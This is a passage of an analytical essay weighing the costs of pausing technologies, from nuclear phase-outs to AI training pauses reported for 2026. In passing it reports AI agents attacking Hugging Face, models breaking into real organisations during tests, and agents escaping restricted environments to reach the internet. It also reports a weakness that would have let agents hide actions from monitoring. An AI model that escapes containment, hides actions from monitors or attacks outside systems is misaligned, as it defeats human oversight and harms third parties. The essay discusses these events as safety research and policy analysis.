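Estimates of the loss range from thousands of lives to millions. *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha, 2019) estimated that Germany's reactor closures caused about 1,100 additional deaths a year, mainly because coal-fired power stations ran more and polluted the air. *Nuclear Power Learning and Deployment Rates* (Peter Lang, 2017) put the worldwide loss at up to 9.5 million deaths by 2015. That figure is best read as an upper limit, because Lang assumed that the rapid growth and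 falling costs of the early years would have continued for half a century and made nuclear power about 90 percent cheaper than it is. The German study is much more reliable, because it compares how power stations ran with how they would have run if a known set of reactors had stayed open.

How much nuclear power a country could recover after a halt depended on what it had kept. Japan shut down all its reactors after Fukushima but left most of them standing. It restarted the first in 2015, and fourteen were back in service by the end of 2024. Countries that stopped building reactors lost experienced engineers and suppliers. The first two reactors the United States built from scratch after a long gap, at Vogtle in Georgia, were about seven years late and cost around $35 billion, more than twice the original estimate. Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus (2016), in *Historical Construction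 Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors*, found that costs fell in South Korea, which kept building reactors.

Even the bans were not always permanent. In 2025, Belgium repealed its planned nuclear phase-out and Italy's government began preparing a return to nuclear power, 35 years after the country closed its last reactors. At the 2.5 percent annual death rate in Bostrom's basic model, nearly three-fifths of the people alive at the start of a 35-year delay would die before it ended, though the delay would be a small loss for a benefit that could last thousands of years.

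Closing reactors removed most of the risk of an accident on a country's own soil, but it increased air pollution wherever coal replaced them. The reactors that kept running also became safer. After Three Mile Island, American operators set up an institute to inspect plants and share lessons, and serious faults became rarer over the following decades. Operators learned from running reactors and from accidents that civilization survived.

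### The AI pauses of 2026

The AI delays of 2026 were short, and each covered only part of a company's work. Some affected reinforcement learning, in which a model earns rewards for succeeding at tasks. Another affected pretraining, the earlier and more expensive stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. The table's August entries come from OpenAI's *Path to Astra* and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, and its GPT-6.1 Astra entry comes from a September Reuters report.

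| What the company held back | How long | Why |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning for models close to release | Two weeks in summer, longer for its largest run | Its AI agents had attacked the company Hugging Face |
| Anthropic: riskier training environments and outside cybersecurity tests | Several weeks in summer | Its models had broken into real organizations during tests |
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models | 11 days from 20 September | A research model had reached the internet |
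| OpenAI: public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved in September | The model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope |
| Anthropic: pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January | To improve security and alignment |

Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that OpenAI shifted resources towards safety during the August pause. In September, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the company had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws that let them escape, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws, tightened its network and resumed training on 1 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026)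 reports that one flaw was in Brotli, a compression tool widely used on the web, so the work also helped people outside the company.

This is good evidence that people can use even 11 days productively. But the repairs only make it harder for a model to escape, and the next model may still try. In a separate review, METR and Redwood Research, two outside groups that evaluate AI safety, found other weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. According to The Straits Times, OpenAI told the two groups it had since patched the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

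*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic acted to hold itself to a higher standard, not because of an incident. The company has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, with more than 100 to follow, and now requires tightly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). It has also fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Nobody has published an estimate of how much this work lowered the risk of catastrophe.

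In September Amodei had hoped that a slowdown would buy "an extra year or two", but six weeks is only about a ninth of one year. If safety work lowers the risk by 10 percent a year, six weeks reduces a 20 percent risk to about 19.8 percent. If it lowers the risk by 8.3 percent a month, as Gan assumes, six weeks reduces it to about 17.7 percent. Even on the existing-people view, the deaths during a six-week delay reduce the prize by less than 0.1 percent, so at a 20 percent risk the delay is worthwhile if safety improves by more than about 3 percent a year. Six weeks is therefore easy to justify, but far too short to achieve what Amodei wants.

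WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that pace, a six-week delay holds back as much progress as a twelve-week delay would have then.

Customers have lost little so far. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that Anthropic released one new model in September and two more in November. The company also continued its smaller research projects. Its shares closed 15.9 percent higher on the day of the announcement, though Tech Trenches notes that funds tracking a stock index had to buy them that day. Anthropic lost more from an earlier delay. It held back its Mythos model from February to June, and Amodei later wrote that this probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

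Tech Trenches also objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date for pretraining or can check when it starts. The company had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in its October share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. That makes it likely that Anthropic moved the date, but doesn't show how long the company would have taken anyway.

### Whether rivals and governments waited

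The AI race seemed to slow for a few weeks in August. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared the mood to a caution flag in motor racing, when drivers may not overtake, but noted that AI companies had made no formal agreement. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that within nine hours on 12 September, the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace. *'We must slow the pace'* (Financial Express, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, agreed with Amodei and promised to admit independent evaluators too. He did not promise a pause of any particular length.

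By late November, OpenAI had released two new models, Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2, and Google had released Gemini Neon, according to the blogger thezvi in *AI #196*. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra therefore left the public without a newer Astra for about two months at most. When Anthropic announced its six-week delay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded within hours by proposing flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become. Such limits might matter later, but OpenAI had resumed its own training on 1 October.

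In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement saying that companies and countries are under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to slow everyone together. They asked the US government to support international work on such tools. In November, OpenAI suggested one possible measure of progress, pretraining perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. If companies published it, rivals could see how fast each was improving.

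Anthropic's policy also reflects this pressure. In February 2026 the company dropped a promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate and said it would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Nine months later it delayed pretraining anyway, although Amodei wrote that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company can therefore be more cautious than its rules require, but it can abandon a voluntary delay just as easily.

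Governments have done little to slow AI development. In September, US President Donald Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI, the Associated Press reported. That month, the United States and China agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents and on further talks, which Amodei welcomed. These steps might help build trust, but neither country has promised to slow down. Amodei insists that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

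People who want a longer pause think this worry is manageable. Lifland would use an American pause to show China that the United States is serious and, if China still raced ahead, would have American companies resume development as slowly as they could without losing. The blogger thezvi argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the American lead is larger than Amodei suggests, and asks him to say whether he would want an indefinite pause if every relevant country joined. The question is useful because Amodei's fear of authoritarian states is no objection to a pause they take part in.

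The cryptographer Whitfield Diffie thinks that people who expect to control the speed of AI development are "deluding themselves" (quoted in Das 2026, *Experts doubtful if AI race can be slowed down*). He was partly wrong, because companies have since stopped important work for weeks. But no company has yet stopped for long enough to let a rival take a clear lead, so his doubt about longer delays still stands.

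### How a pause can backfire

Bostrom lists fourteen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. The next table compares them with the cases above and adds a few examples.

| What could go wrong | Closest case |
|---|---|
| The pause comes too early, and people refuse to pause again later | None. Companies did not act on the 2023 call to pause |
| Badly designed rules add costs without reducing the real risks | Golden rice, if its supporters are right about the rules |
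| Work moves underground or to less careful people or countries | None clear. Harvard's insulin work moved to a more secure laboratory |
| An exemption for national security pushes work into the military | None |
| People ignore a warning, nothing happens, and they stop listening | The 2023 call at first, but support for slowing down had grown by 2026 |
| The campaign makes countries compete harder | None clear |
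| Countries cheat on an agreement or accuse others of cheating | The Soviet Union's secret germ-weapons programme, which broke the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention |
| Recession and pessimism lead to conflict | None |
| Other dangers last longer | Air pollution after Germany closed reactors, and vitamin A deficiency |
| Enforcement leads towards totalitarian rule | None |
| Computing power and algorithms improve during the pause, and AI then leaps ahead | None so far |
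| Some campaigners turn to violence | The destroyed rice trial, and a rocket attack on a French reactor under construction in 1982 |
| Supporters of the technology close ranks and play down the risks | None clear. In 2026 the leading AI companies endorsed a slower pace |
| A temporary pause becomes permanent or never quite ends | Nuclear power in Austria, and for 35 years in Italy |

About half of the dangers on the list have no clear historical match. This is only weak evidence that those dangers are small, because several could arise only from a long pause that governments enforced worldwide, and nobody has tried one.

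The danger that a pause becomes permanent has the clearest precedent. Bostrom expects a pause to be less likely to become permanent if experts impose it for practical reasons than if a mass movement turns people against the technology itself. The histories of recombinant DNA and nuclear power fit this view. The scientists who stopped recombinant DNA research wanted to resume it and had scheduled a conference to decide how. In Austria and Italy, voters who mostly wanted no nuclear power at all decided against it, and reversing that decision required new political support.

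How long a delay lasts also depends on what happens if the regulator does nothing. Golden rice stayed out of farmers' fields until a government approved it, so a regulator could extend the delay by not acting. According to Mynavi News, Amodei wants a law that would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to improve the next one. That wait would end unless the regulator extended it. He also wants regulators to be able to block training when a model is too dangerous, and such a block could last much longer if the law set no standard for lifting it.

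Competition makes it hard for one company's pause to become permanent. Bostrom considers a pause by the leading company relatively attractive because it ends when a competitor catches up. All the pauses of 2026 were decisions by single companies, and OpenAI's two training pauses ended within weeks. But competition also makes it hard for a company to wait for a year or two.

These cases offer no real precedent for a build-up of unused computing power. Nuclear engineering went backwards when construction stopped, and nothing suggests that genetic research leapt ahead dangerously after its seven-month pause. AI is different because chips and algorithms can improve while the largest models wait. Bostrom adds that people would also miss the chance to adapt to weaker systems, and that a long enough pause might end with dangerous models running on consumer hardware. In Gan's scenario, computing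 power quadruples in a year. At that rate it grows by only about 17 percent in six weeks, so the pauses of 2026 were too short to test the effect of a build-up. UA.News notes that Anthropic's continuing research will make up for part of the delay, which is a small example of the same mechanism.

### How far these cases can be trusted

These three cases are famous partly because people use them in arguments about caution, and a different choice of cases would give a different impression. In 1960 and 1961, the American drug regulator Frances Kelsey refused to approve the sedative thalidomide without better evidence of safety. The drug caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 children worldwide, but in very few Americans. A delay of about a year prevented enormous harm. Three or four examples can show that delay sometimes does little harm and sometimes a great deal, but not how often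 each happens.

These cases also can't show what would have happened if the technologies had not been held back. Nobody knows how quickly farmers would have adopted golden rice, or how many reactors Americans would have built if they had feared nuclear power less but costs had been just as high. Recombinant DNA research may have caused no harm because the precautions worked or because they were never necessary, and the later experiments favour the second explanation.

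None of the older technologies put most of its own prize at risk, either. If golden rice had failed, people could still have used other sources of vitamin A, and other reactors and energy sources remain after a nuclear accident. The cases are therefore much better evidence about what people lose by waiting than about the main benefit that advocates of an AI delay expect.

The AI pauses are more directly relevant, but they are recent and short, and most accounts of them come from the companies. Anthropic's will be a better test in January, because the company has said it will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety. If it does wait longer while rivals release stronger models, outsiders will learn something about how much of its lead a company will give up.
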